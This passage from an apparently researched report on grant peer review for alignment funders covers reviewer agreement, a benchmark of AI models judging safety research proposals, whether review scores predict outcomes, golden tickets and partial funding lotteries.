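| NIH (Erosheva and colleagues) | 2,076 | Full | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| Four Norwegian funders (Hesselberg and colleagues) | 24,690 | Broad | 0.18 to 0.29 | 0.40 to 0.55 |
| NIH (Forscher and colleagues) | 48 | All eventually funded | 0.08 | 0.2 |
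| NIH (Pier and colleagues, 2018) | 25 | All eventually funded | 0 | 0 |

A funder that doesn't screen applications and has three people review each one can probably expect a reliability between 0.4 and 0.65, which is good enough to remove the weakest. The lower rows are a better guide to how reliably the funder can then choose among the applications that everyone considers respectable.

Reviewers can agree closely even when reliability is low. Reviewers for the Foundation Dam, one of the Norwegian funders, differed from the average score for an application by only 0.54 points on a seven-point scale, the smallest gap of the four. Yet the foundation also had the lowest reliability, because its applications all received similar scores. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, found very high agreement among reviewers for a European Union research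 program, and suggest that the high quality of the proposals may be part of the reason. When reviewers agree because the applications are similar, their scores give little help to a funder who has to reject most applicants.

### What reviewers agree and disagree about

Reviewers agree more about investigators than about the research they propose. NIH asks reviewers to score several criteria separately, including the investigator. Forscher and colleagues found that three reviewers' average score for the investigator had a reliability of about 0.3, higher than for any other criterion. For the significance of the research, a funder would need 17 to 21 reviewers to reach a reliability of 0.5. They speculate that reviewers judge investigators by counting their past grants and publications, which anyone can do in much the same way. They add that such a shortcut can be reliable without being a valid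 measure of the work.

This may also help explain why ordinary NIH reviews look more reliable than experimental ones. Reviewers in ordinary reviews know whose application they are reading, but Forscher et al. and Pier et al. replaced the applicants' names, so their reviewers could not rely on a shared opinion of a famous laboratory. An alignment funder could raise agreement among its reviewers by telling them to give more weight to track records, but this would favor established teams, and the agreement would not be evidence about which agenda is right.

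Choosing reviewers with more expertise doesn't seem to increase agreement. Hesselberg and colleagues predicted that hand-picked specialists would disagree less than general panel members, but found that they disagreed about 15% more. Specialists may notice debatable points that others miss, or funders may send them the most complicated applications, which could explain the result. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* also found that expertise didn't increase agreement.

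Baig and colleagues recommend giving reviewers proposals from their own narrow areas, partly because many disagreements in their study came from different beliefs about how techniques would work. Matching reviewers this way might prevent mistakes about earlier work. But an interpretability specialist and a control specialist could both know the literature thoroughly and still have opposite expectations about future models. If the Norwegian result carries over to alignment, the funder should choose specialists for the quality of their reasons and not expect them to agree.

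Correcting for harsh and generous reviewers would do little to reduce disagreement. Hesselberg and colleagues found that stable differences between reviewers accounted for only 3% of the variation in disagreement. Adjusting scores to remove these differences would reduce disagreement by about 1.5%. Disagreement was about 6% lower when reviewers were given more responsibility for reading an application in depth. Most disagreement comes from how particular reviewers judge particular applications.

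None of these studies had the same reviewers score the same applications again months later, so a funder can't tell from them how much of the disagreement is lasting difference of opinion and how much is error.

### Discussion makes a panel agree with itself

To test whether discussion removes reviewers' mistakes, Pier and colleagues recruited 42 scientists who had already reviewed for NIH and split them into four panels that reviewed the same pool of 25 cancer research applications. On each panel, three reviewers read an application in advance and scored it from 1 (best) to 9. In a filmed meeting, the panel then discussed the half of the applications with the better preliminary scores, spending about 15 minutes on each, before all its members gave a final score.

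They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when scores match perfectly and 0 when they match no better than chance.

| Scores compared | Agreement within a panel | Agreement between panels |
|---|---|---|
| Three assigned reviewers, before discussion | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| The same three, after discussion | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| The whole panel, after discussion | 0.67 | −0.05 |

During discussion, members of the same panel came to agree with one another, but the panels moved further apart. Before the meeting, three reviewers on one panel gave one application an average score of 2.0, and three on another gave it 3.3. After discussion, the gap was 3 points. The application with the best final average had impressed only one panel, and two others gave it such poor preliminary scores that they never discussed it.

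The films suggest how this happened. NIH labels scores with words such as "excellent" and "outstanding" but doesn't define them closely, so each panel worked out for itself what a number meant. In one meeting, all three reviewers had settled on a 4 when the chair remarked that this was a very good score for an application with such serious problems. All three changed to 5, although the remark added no information about the science. NIH also encourages members to stay within the range that the assigned reviewers announce, since it expects anyone who scores outside it to say so.

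The evidence that discussion increases disagreement between panels is weaker than the table suggests. Only 12 applications were discussed by two or more panels, and the increase in the spread between panels just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* also cites studies in which discussion moved only 10% to 13% of proposals across the funding line, fewer than these examples might suggest. The safer conclusion, which the Finnish experiment supports, is that agreement within a panel after a meeting is poor evidence that another panel would agree.

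This applies to foundations, where an investigator and an approver discuss a grant before deciding. They may reach a real consensus that still depends on who took part. At Coefficient Giving, for example, nobody can see what different staff would have chosen. A foundation could get some idea by asking staff to record their opinions before they meet, and by occasionally sending the same proposals to a separate group. Both would cost far less than running a parallel foundation.

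### Agreement on AI safety proposals

Baig and colleagues' study is the most direct measurement of reviewer agreement for alignment funders. Ten researchers judged three proposals for each of 45 research questions, with four researchers assigned to each question. The four scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed them in two separate pairs, and could then revise their scores. When one researcher prefers proposal A to proposal B, we can check how often the two researchers in the other pair, who took no part in that researcher's discussion, have the same preference. Guessing would give 50%.

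Each researcher also reported how confident they were. The table shows agreement with the other pair by level of confidence.

| Confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgments | 53% | 49% |

Overall, these researchers hardly agreed, though the result may not be much worse than in medicine. If scores follow a normal distribution and a single review has a reliability of 0.2, two reviewers will put a random pair of proposals in the same order about 56% of the time. A reliability of 0.34 raises that only to 61%. Agreement of 53% corresponds to a reliability of about 0.1, but with 370 comparisons the true rate could easily be anywhere from 48% to 58%, so alignment reviewers could be as consistent as Norwegian grant reviewers or could be guessing.

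Discussion didn't raise the researchers' overall agreement with outsiders, just as it didn't bring the medical panels closer together. But agreement on strongly confident judgments rose from 59% to 68%, which is the main reason to think that the researchers perceived something real. Averaging the scores that two partners had given before they talked produced only 57% agreement, so the gain seems to have come from the conversation rather than from combining two scores. The format may have helped, because the researchers talked in pairs and revised their own scores, with no panel score to settle on, and the conversations exposed misreadings.

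But the 68% comes from only about 60 comparisons. Even if they were independent, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points either way. In Baig and colleagues' breakdown by researcher, one person supplied 30 of 58 comparisons, and three of the ten had no strongly confident judgments to compare. Agreement rose for each of the other seven, though some contributed only two or three comparisons.

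The team's headline figure, that the other researchers agreed 77% of the time, comes from a narrower set of 92 pairs of proposals chosen for TASTE, a benchmark for AI models. The team kept only pairs where one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least 2 points apart, and they limited how often any proposal could appear. Many pairs compared proposals for different research questions, so the team often had to combine scores from two people to get a comparison. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

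Researchers agree fairly well when one of them is sure and sees a large difference. A funder can therefore ask reviewers for their confidence along with their scores, and treat proposals with only small differences as tied. It can't assume that its reviewers will agree 77% of the time across all the proposals it receives.

Real agreement may be higher than Baig and colleagues found. The team selected the AI-written proposals in several rounds, starting with about 80 ideas per question and showing researchers only three. This probably removed most of the obviously bad ideas, which are the easiest to agree about. If so, the remaining proposals varied little in quality, and Erosheva and colleagues' objection applies here too. The reviewers also had at most four years of experience and sometimes judged work outside their own areas. Senior grantmakers with more time might agree more, although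 the evidence on expertise gives little reason to count on it.

It is unclear whether AI-written proposals resemble human ones. In December 2025, the team secretly included two proposals from an earlier AI system in a real selection meeting for a research fellowship. The selectors didn't notice, and ranked one 37th out of 74 and the other last.

On the other hand, all the proposals were for short empirical projects in a few related areas, such as control and overseeing more capable models. Nobody had to compare an interpretability project with a theoretical paper on agency, so agreement across the whole field could easily be lower.

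### Could AI models review proposals?

Baig and colleagues built TASTE to test whether AI models choose the proposals that experienced researchers prefer. A funder might consider using a model if human reviewers are inconsistent and short of time, since a model can read every application in a few minutes. The 19 models tested scored between about 41% and 60%, compared with 77% for people. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, and nearly all the others were too close to 50% to rule out guessing. Each model's score had a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the ranking of the models is unreliable.

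Skill at other tasks did not seem to help much. Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. Deciding which safety research is worth doing may be a separate skill, or at least one that models don't learn from the usual training.

The comparison with people is somewhat unfair to the models, because the researchers answered after talking with a colleague, while each model judged alone. Researchers judging alone agreed with one another only 53% of the time on the unfiltered comparisons, which is close to chance. An AI reviewer that guessed at random could therefore agree with experts about as often as they agree with each other, so that level of agreement isn't enough reason to accept one. TASTE sets a harder standard by using only cases where people agree.

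Some of the models' errors look fixable. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised scores by 17 points on the 18 affected pairs. Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs drawn from different questions, where this problem mattered less. It also improved from 48% to 60% when allowed more reasoning. Giving models examples of researchers' past choices had mixed results, partly because some models learned only which techniques a particular researcher liked.

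More fundamentally, the models and the researchers favored different qualities. The team asked five of the models which proposal in each pair was more important and which was newer. The models' overall choices closely followed their own ratings of importance (correlations of 0.56 to 0.83), but those ratings had little to do with what the researchers chose. The researchers tended to choose the proposals that the models rated as newer (correlations of 0.36 to 0.51). The models could apparently recognize novelty well enough, but it had almost no effect on their overall choices.

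That doesn't prove the models wrong, because TASTE treats the researchers' preferences as the right answers. A model with better judgment than the researchers would lose points wherever it disagreed with them. But a funder can't tell such a model from one that is simply mistaken, and by relying on it would be letting whoever trained it choose the standard. The problem would grow if several funders used the same model, because an applicant it rated poorly would lose the second and third chances that independent funders are supposed to provide.

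A model could do the more modest job of checking facts. In Baig and colleagues' study, about a quarter of disagreements arose mainly from misreadings or ignorance of earlier work. The model could point out where a reviewer's comments contradict the proposal, or list earlier papers the reviewer seems to have missed, and leave the score to the reviewer. TASTE doesn't test this, but a funder could try it cheaply by giving such notes to half of its reviewers and comparing how often reviewers in each half changed their minds.

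## Whether review scores predict research outcomes

Reviewers who disagree can still be useful to a funder, because each score may contain a little information about a project's prospects along with a lot of error. Suppose one reviewer's scores correlate with the later results of the research at only 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect forecast. If r₁ is the correlation for one reviewer and ρ is the inter-rater reliability, the correlation for the average of k reviewers is

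rₖ = r₁ × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

Predictive validity is how well review scores forecast the later results of the research. If one reviewer's scores have a reliability of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.2 with later results, averaging three reviewers' scores raises the correlation to 0.29 and averaging ten raises it to 0.38, but no number of reviewers could raise it above 0.45. If individual reviewers' scores have no correlation with results, the average of a hundred such reviewers' scores won't either. A panel can therefore be reliable and still lack predictive validity.

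### Why outcome studies are hard

Testing whether scores predict outcomes requires comparing them with what the projects achieved, but funders usually see results only for the projects they paid for. They could follow up rejected applicants, but if a rejected project produces nothing, the lack of money may be the reason. Most studies therefore compare funded projects with one another, which hides much of reviewers' ability to predict results. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (Lindner and Nakamura, 2015) illustrates the problem with a selection test for pilots. Test scores correlated with success in training at 0.64, but when the training school admitted only the top-scoring 13% of applicants, the correlation among those admitted was 0.18.

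They then examined 39,337 applications from 2007 and 2008 for the R01, the standard NIH research grant. NIH gives each application a percentile, where 10 means the top tenth. It funded 17.4% of these applications, and 97% of those funded were at the 30th percentile or better. The few funded applications with worse scores were not typical of applications scored that low. Between the 35th and 40th percentiles, NIH funded about one application in 32. Its staff chose the ones they thought stood out and negotiated changes before funding them. If such a project does well, the reviewers may still have been right about the version they read.

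This makes scores look less predictive than they are. But NIH also cut the budgets and durations of low-scoring projects more than those of high-scoring ones, which has the opposite effect because the low-scoring projects had less money and time to produce results.

Lindner and Nakamura conclude that nobody had yet run a proper test of NIH peer review. They worked for the NIH center that manages most of the reviews, so they had some interest in rejecting studies that made the reviews look bad, but the statistical problem is real. A proper test would have to fund projects at random from the whole range of scores, including some that reviewers rated poorly.

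### How the same grants supported opposite conclusions

The large study most favorable to review scores is *Big names or big ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015), which followed 137,215 R01 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Li and Agha counted the papers that acknowledged each grant within five years, the citations those papers had received by 2013, and related patents. To test whether reviewers added anything to what a funder could learn from an applicant's CV, they compared applicants with increasingly similar backgrounds. The table shows how much less a grant produced when its score was one standard deviation (about ten percentile points) worse.

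| What the comparison holds constant | Papers | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −14.6% | −18.6% |
| Field and year | −8.8% | −19.6% |
| Also the applicant's publication record | −7.4% | −15.2% |
| Also career stage, past grants, institution, gender and ethnicity | −7.3% | −14.8% |

Applicants' publication records explained about a fifth of the link between review scores and citations. Most of the rest remained with every control included, so reviewers seem to have learned something from the proposals themselves.

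Scores predicted exceptional papers better than ordinary ones. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 22% fewer papers in the top 0.1% by citations. This difference was largest among the best-scoring grants and nearly disappeared between the 20th and 30th percentiles. Scores did not help identify projects that would produce little-cited papers. The scores' ability to predict exceptional papers is encouraging for a funder who wants one outstanding result, though Li and Agha couldn't check directly whether NIH had rejected proposals that would have done even better.

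A year later, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalyzed the same data and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants at the 20th percentile or better, since NIH rarely funded anything worse by then. Within that group, scores explained about 1% of the variation in output. Grants at the second percentile or better did earn more citations, but grants from the third to the twentieth percentile differed little from each other. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect percentile of zero, 17% produced no papers or papers that nobody cited.

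They also calculated the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen more productive grant had a better score than a randomly chosen less productive one. The AUC was 0.54, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

The two papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. The average grant in Li and Agha's data received 291 citations, so a 15% drop is about 44. But the standard deviation was 574, because a few grants received thousands of citations and many received hardly any. An agency that makes thousands of grants can gain a good deal from a 15% difference in the average, while a foundation choosing between two strong applicants learns very little from their scores.

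Fang and colleagues' narrower range of scores also weakens the correlation, as it did for the pilots. Their result applies to a funder who has already removed the weak proposals and must choose among the rest, but it can't show whether reviewers helped to remove the weak ones.

In *Predicting Productivity Returns on Investment*, Lauer, Danthi and colleagues (2015) identified another reason for conflicting results. They studied 6,873 grants from the NIH heart institute and counted papers in the top 10% by citations. Grants with better scores produced slightly more of these papers (the AUC was 0.52), but also had larger budgets. Scores were unrelated to the number of top papers per million dollars spent. Li and Agha did not control for grant size, so part of their 15% may reflect money rather than reviewers' insight. It is unclear how much, because NIH sets budgets partly in response to scores.

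Smaller studies also conflict. Fang and colleagues cite two that found no correlation, one covering over 400 grant renewals at another NIH institute. *The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures* (Gallo, Carpenter and colleagues, 2014) found a moderate correlation between scores and citations for 227 projects that a biomedical program funded out of 2,063 applications.

### What happened when NIH funded projects below the line

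In 2009 the US economic stimulus gave NIH $10.4 billion to spend within two years. Some of it went to applications that reviewers had rated well but NIH could not otherwise afford. This gave researchers a rare chance to see what projects below the funding line would produce if funded.

Danthi and colleagues (2015) compared 165 heart-research grants that missed the funding cutoff with 458 that met it. According to Wang's summary of the study, the grants that missed the cutoff had smaller budgets and less time, but their citation impact per million dollars was statistically indistinguishable from that of the others.

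Results described as "indistinguishable" could still differ substantially. If these grants varied as much as Li and Agha's did, samples of 165 and 458 would give a margin of error of about 35% of the average, so the study could easily have missed a 15% difference.

*Project Selection in NIH* (Park, Lee and Kim, 2014) examined the same policy across all of NIH, which used stimulus money to fund 3,869 below-line projects in 2009 alone. These projects had 13.8% less citation impact per dollar than regular ones. They were also 2.2 percentage points less likely to produce a paper in the top 5%, but no more likely to produce nothing. The gap almost disappeared when Park and colleagues accounted for features such as team size, the team's recent grant money and its institution's record of winning grants. NIH might therefore have made similar choices using those features alone, which fits poorly with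 Li and Agha's finding that reviewers added information.

The larger study gives the better estimate of the difference, and it suggests that projects above the funding line were somewhat better than those below it. Neither study covers proposals far below the line. Reviewers had judged every proposal in these studies worth funding, so the comparison mainly shows what a funder could expect from a slightly larger budget.

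### What citations leave out

All these studies judge research by papers, patents or citations. Lindner and Nakamura object that scientists often cite a paper because it helps them persuade readers, and cite striking positive results much more than equally relevant small or null ones. Some papers with more than a thousand citations have turned out to be wrong or impossible to reproduce.

Citations would be an especially poor measure for alignment funders. They depend on how many people work on a subject, and far more people work on iterative alignment than on control. A control paper could be important to everyone in that area and still earn fewer citations than a routine paper on iterative alignment. A funder that rewarded citations would therefore tend to send more money to agendas that are already large. It could also favor a technique that makes models more capable without making anyone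 safer over a result that persuades people to abandon a useless method.

Citations show that other researchers found a use for the work, and no better measure exists for tens of thousands of projects. The studies are fair evidence of whether panels can predict what their own field will value, but much weaker evidence of whether a panel would recognize a good idea that the field was going to neglect.

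### Testing golden tickets on rejected papers

A machine learning conference offers a way around the problem of unfunded projects. A rejected paper already exists, and its authors can post it online or publish it elsewhere, so people can cite it. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) also publishes the individual scores of the papers it rejects. Wang's test of golden tickets used rejected papers from 2017 to 2024, leaving out 2020, when reviewers could give only four different scores. It compared five rules for filling extra places:

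- **Panel mean:** take the papers with the highest average scores.
- **Highest score:** take the papers with the highest single score.
- **Lone support:** take the papers with an unusually large gap between their two highest scores, as a stand-in for the golden ticket.
- **Score variance:** take the papers on which reviewers disagreed most, whether the unusual reviewer loved the paper or hated it.
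- **Lottery:** draw papers at random.

Wang judged the results by each paper's citations over two years, expressed as a percentile among all submissions from the same year. The table shows how many percentile points each rule's choices were above or below the lottery's, with 95% intervals in parentheses. It gives the number of extra places as a percentage of the papers accepted each year.

| Rule | 1% extra places | 10% extra places |
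|---|---|---|
| Panel mean | 10.7 (2.7 to 16.0) | 6.6 (4.1 to 8.7) |
| Highest score | 9.2 (2.1 to 16.3) | 5.6 (3.6 to 8.5) |
| Score variance | 0.7 (−6.3 to 8.9) | 1.9 (−0.3 to 4.3) |
| Lone support | 3.8 (−6.6 to 10.4) | −1.1 (−3.6 to 1.0) |

With 10% extra places, the panel mean beat lone support by 7.75 points, and most of that lead comes from the panel mean's advantage over the lottery. It had this advantage even though the conference had already removed most of the papers with high averages, which should have made the remaining scores less informative. The advantage was modest, at about a quarter of the standard deviation among rejected papers.

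The rule based on the highest score also did well, but this isn't good evidence for trusting a single enthusiastic reviewer, because a paper with one very high score usually has a good average too. When Wang removed the part of the highest score that the average and the number of reviewers could explain, the advantage over the lottery disappeared.

Another comparison paired papers from the same year that had the same average score and number of reviewers. In each pair, one paper had at least one score above the estimated bar for acceptance and the other had none. Across the 698 pairs with citation data, the two groups differed by only 0.17 points on the citation measure, so knowing whether a paper had such a score added almost nothing to what Wang could predict from its average.

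Wang found citation records for 70% of the papers, but for only 55% to 61% of those from 2022 onward. The ranking of the rules stayed the same under three assumptions about the papers without records. But the result could be wrong if those papers include most of the ones that lone supporters were right about.

The evidence is also weakest where the fewest extra papers are chosen. A golden ticket is meant to be scarce, so the most relevant column is the one with 1% extra places, or roughly 70 papers. In that column, lone support did slightly better than the lottery, but the interval is too wide to rule out either a substantial benefit or a substantial loss.

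For grants, the biggest gap in the study is that no reviewer used a real golden ticket. Wang couldn't tell whether a reviewer who scored one paper highly did the same for all the others, because ICLR gives reviewers a new alias for each paper. About 62% of the rejected papers had at least one score above the estimated bar, so a reviewer with one golden ticket would have to choose among their favorites, perhaps using knowledge that the scores don't capture.

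Reviewers were also reading finished papers, which included the results. Proposals have no results yet, and a lone supporter may know from experience that a difficult experiment will work, so they have more chance to be right when the others are wrong. But the lack of results also leaves more room for wishful thinking, so it's hard to say whether golden tickets would do better for grants than for papers.

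Wang's study gives alignment funders a reason to distrust a lone reviewer's enthusiasm as a predictor of how well a project will do by the field's current standards. It offers little evidence about disputes over the standards themselves. It also suggests an alternative to golden tickets, which is to spend any money left for a few more projects on those with the next-highest average scores. Golden tickets are worth using only if they pick better projects than this.

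Many scientists would nevertheless be more willing to fund proposals that divide reviewers. In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) showed biomedical researchers real project abstracts with invented review scores and asked which projects they would fund. On average, the researchers would accept a mean score 0.1 points worse for one more unit of variance. Their preference for disagreement was stronger when the project was close to their own field. Using the preferences of researchers close to a project's field would reverse about 10% of funding decisions when money was tight. Carson and colleagues couldn't test whether the divisive projects would have turned out better, because NIH would not release individual reviewers' scores.

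### Golden tickets in use

Villum Fonden, a Danish private foundation, has used a golden ticket since 2017 in the Villum Experiment, its program for untested, risky ideas. According to the foundation's *Villum Experiment selection process*, the 2025 panel had 21 members, and three of them rated each application independently. Each member could cast one "decisive vote", and the foundation tries to fund every application that receives one. Panel members don't know who the applicants are, according to the foundation's *Villum Experiment 2025*. Staff and a working group check the CVs of the highest-ranked applicants afterwards, and in earlier rounds everyone passed. Anonymity stops reviewers from spending their votes on famous names, but it also prevents them from backing someone whose ability they know firsthand.

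Nobody has published a comparison of what the projects chosen by decisive votes achieved with what the runners-up would have achieved. Aarhus University's *experiential affordances of research grant conditions* describes a study based on interviews with 24 grant recipients about their experience. Wang cites another study that used interviews and surveys to examine how grantees saw risk. Recipients can say whether a grant encouraged them to try something unusual, but not whether the reviewer who chose them had better judgment than the panel. The program also combines decisive votes with anonymous applications and independent scoring, so even if its projects did unusually well, it would be hard to tell which feature was responsible.

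The US National Science Foundation (NSF) also plans to try golden tickets. Its fiscal year 2027 budget request proposed an office to study how science works and, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), gave golden tickets as one example of what the office might explore. Stone (2026) confirmed on September 10, in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*, that the agency would experiment with them to find promising ideas that "may be too divisive for committee consensus". Every funded proposal would still have to meet a standard of scientific rigor. COSSA's *White House Issues ‘Golden Age of Science’ Report and 2028 Research Priorities* reports that one NSF directorate is already running a pilot. Wang notes that NSF's proposal includes no plan to evaluate outcomes.

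Zhang (2026), in *Researchers Skeptical of NSF Metascience Plan*, reports that some researchers doubt NSF's motives and worry that its new office could weaken peer review and let politics influence grants. Mary Feeney, who used to run NSF's program on the science of science, told Zhang that such an office needs to be independent and trusted. A golden ticket moves power from a panel to one person, so it matters who picks that person.

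Wang suggests that an agency compare actual tickets with other ways of spending the same money, and decide before seeing the results how large a difference would matter. Villum Fonden may be able to start sooner than NSF, because it already has years of decisive votes and could track the applicants it rejected. It would still need to separate the reviewer's judgment from the effect of the grant, for example by funding some runners-up.

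## What trials of funding lotteries found

In a partial lottery, reviewers remove the weak proposals and a random draw picks winners from the rest, so disagreements are settled by chance rather than by one reviewer with a golden ticket. Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, made the case for this in American medical research, arguing that panels can't accurately rank the strongest proposals and that reviewers' biases matter more when few applicants can win. Several funders have since tried it. Their trials give fairly good evidence about who applies and how people react, but very little about whether the research turns out better or worse.

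### How a partial lottery runs

Starting in 2017, the Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder, chose some grants by lottery in Experiment!, a program that gave up to €120,000 to risky ideas in science and engineering. *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum*, an article by Knoke for the foundation, describes the procedure. In each round, staff shortlisted 80 to 120 applications that fitted the program. Two jurors with relevant expertise assessed each one without knowing who had written it. The jury then met and picked the best 15 to 20. Staff put every fundable application, including the jury's picks, into a lottery drum and drew the same number while the foundation's legal adviser watched.

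The British Academy uses a lottery to decide every award in its small grants program for the humanities and social sciences. According to *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), its fellows check applications against a quality threshold, and all those that pass enter the draw. About 60% pass. In the 2025–26 round, the Academy received over 1,200 applications and awarded 244 grants of up to £10,000, so an applicant who passed had roughly a one in three chance of getting a grant.

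Other funders use a draw only for applications near the funding line, where the decision is uncertain. Davies and Ingram, in *Sceptics and champions*, report a small trial at the University of Leeds, where pairs of reviewers answered six yes-or-no questions about each of 26 new applications. Six applications passed every question and received funding. Six more failed one minor question, and a draw gave the last available grant to one of them.

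A funder can also hold the draw before anyone reviews the proposals, as Freiraum, a German program for improving university teaching, did in 2023 and 2024. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2024 round. Applicants sent in 6,033 outlines of up to 1,500 characters. Staff removed the ineligible ones and drew 500, whose authors could then write a full proposal. Reviewers read the 461 proposals that arrived, and 152 won funding. Applicants who lose the draw don't have to write a full proposal, but a strong outline has no better chance of being drawn than a weak one.

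### When a draw funds the weaker proposal

A lottery among all proposals above a score threshold has a flaw. Suppose a funder has four proposals and can afford two. Three reviewers score each proposal from 0 to 10, and the funder considers a proposal fundable if its average score is at least 4. The table shows each proposal's chance of an award under different kinds of lottery.

| Proposal | Scores | Average | Equal draw above the threshold | Draw based on ranges | Smooth lottery |
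|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 6, 7, 8 | 7 | 67% | 50% | 80% |
| C | 2, 2, 8 | 4 | 67% | 50% | 20% |
| D | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the equal draw, A, B and C compete for two awards, so A has a one in three chance of losing while C wins. Every reviewer scored A above C, so few applicants would accept the draw as a tie-break.

The Swiss National Science Foundation avoids the problem by estimating a range of plausible quality for each proposal. For simplicity, this example uses the range from a proposal's lowest score to its highest. The foundation puts a provisional funding line at the estimate for the last proposal the budget would cover, which is B's average of 7. A gets an award because its whole range is above the line, and D gets nothing because its whole range is below it. The ranges for B and C both include 7, so a lottery between them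 decides the other award.

Goldberg and colleagues proposed a more general method, called MERIT, in 2025. If two proposals' ranges overlap, MERIT treats either order as possible. It sets each proposal's chance of funding to maximize the expected number of true top proposals funded under the least favorable ranking consistent with the ranges. In the example, A is certainly among the best two, and the other could be B or C. Funding A and B would include only one of the best two if C is better than B. Funding A and tossing a coin between B and C would include 1.5 of the best two on average, whichever of B and C is better. MERIT also never funds a proposal while rejecting another whose range is entirely higher.

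With only four proposals, MERIT and the Swiss rule give the same answer. In larger competitions, MERIT can give proposals in the draw different chances, whereas the Swiss rule gives them all the same chance. Goldberg and colleagues tested both rules on simulated reviews that followed the Swiss funder's statistical model, and the two rules chose about equally well. When any order consistent with the ranges could be true, MERIT selected up to 19 percentage points more of the top proposals in the worst case, a measure it was designed to maximize. MERIT's designers acknowledge that it assumes every applicant wants the same amount of money, which is rarely true of alignment applicants.

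How a funder models error when it constructs the ranges affects which proposals it treats as indistinguishable, and can matter more than which of these rules it uses. Goldberg and colleagues applied the Swiss rule to 353 real Swiss proposals from 2020. With ranges from the Swiss model, 3.7% of the proposals entered the draw, or about 13 competing for 7 places. When they built the ranges by replacing each missing score with the lowest and then the highest possible value, 26.9% entered the draw.

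Even with ranges, a small change in one review can greatly change an applicant's chance. If C's one enthusiastic reviewer had given it 6 instead of 8, the Swiss rule would have rejected it, cutting its chance from 50% to zero. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, found that changing one review by one point could shift an applicant's chance by more than 30 percentage points under existing designs. This defeats much of the purpose of a draw, which is to make tiny differences in scores matter less.

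They suggest a smooth lottery, in which the chance of an award rises in a straight line with the score:

chance = w × score + b, with results below 0 set to 0 and results above 1 set to 1

The funder chooses the slope, w, and then adjusts b until the chances add up to the number of awards. With a slope of 0.2, b must be −0.6 for the four proposals above. B's chance is 0.2 × 7 − 0.6 = 0.8, and C's is 0.2.

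Suppose C's most enthusiastic reviewer gives it 7 instead of 8, which lowers its average to 3.67. In the equal draw, C drops below the threshold and its chance falls from 67% to zero, while A and B become certain to win. In the smooth lottery, C's chance falls from 20% to 17% and B's rises from 80% to 83%. With this slope and three reviewers, changing one score by one point moves the chances by at most about 13 percentage points in total. A flatter slope makes the chances change even less, but shifts some of the chance of winning from stronger proposals to weaker ones.

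The smooth lottery can't always be combined with MERIT's rule against passing over a clearly better proposal. If no ranges overlap, that rule requires funding proposals in order of score, so a tiny change in scores can make the last winner lose its funding. Goldberg and colleagues recommend using ranges for a funder who doesn't trust the numbers on the scoring scale, and the smooth lottery for one who mainly wants to limit the influence of any single review.

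How each lottery treats C matters most for a field with deep disagreements. Two reviewers think C is poor and one thinks it is excellent. A draw based on ranges gives C the same chance as B, which everyone quite likes. The smooth lottery counts only C's average and gives it a quarter of B's chance. If lone enthusiasts are usually mistaken, as they seemed to be at the machine learning conference in Wang's study, the smooth lottery is closer to right. If the three reviewers belong to rival agendas, the range preserves a disagreement that the average mostly removes.

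### Who applies and who wins

The clearest effect of funding lotteries has been on who applies. The British Academy introduced its lottery in 2022. Thomas, Barnett and Emond compared applications before and after the change with those to two of the Academy's fellowship programs, and found about 500 additional applicants a year (*Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change*, 2025). Numbers rose in every group they examined, but disproportionately among Asian and British Asian researchers.

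It is less clear that the draw treated those applicants more fairly once they applied. According to the British Academy, Asian and British Asian researchers submitted 13% of applications and won 11% of awards before the change, compared with 19% and 17% after it. Their share of awards was about two percentage points below their share of applications both times, so the rise in their share of awards seems to come almost entirely from the rise in their share of applications. A fair draw can't systematically favor anyone, so any remaining gap probably arises when reviewers apply the quality threshold, though rounding and luck could also explain two points. The Academy also wanted the new process to take applicants less time, which could have attracted some of them whether or not they liked the lottery.

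In Volkswagen's program, women led one in six winning projects before 2017 and one in four once the draw began. The new share matched women's share of applicants. Knoke attributes the increase to career stage, since early-career researchers did better under the draw and more of them are women. DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025), an account of a talk by one of the program's managers, adds that smaller subject areas also won more often, although the mix of applicants stayed much the same.

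Freiraum's results look similar but are harder to interpret. Women made up 41% of applicants and 38% of winners in 2022, and about 45% of applicants and 47% of winners in the two lottery years. But in 2022 Freiraum accepted full proposals in order of arrival until it had 600, which gave an advantage to people who had time to write one quickly. Dropping that rule, or asking for a much shorter first application, may have helped women more than the lottery did. Luebber and colleagues also tested only for an increase. In a test for a change in either direction, the difference in awards would not have reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

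A draw can also produce an unbalanced result by luck, especially when there are few awards. Leeds planned to repeat its draw if the winners came disproportionately from a privileged group. That may be a reasonable safeguard, but it lets staff throw out a result, and applicants have to trust them not to misuse that power.

### Workload

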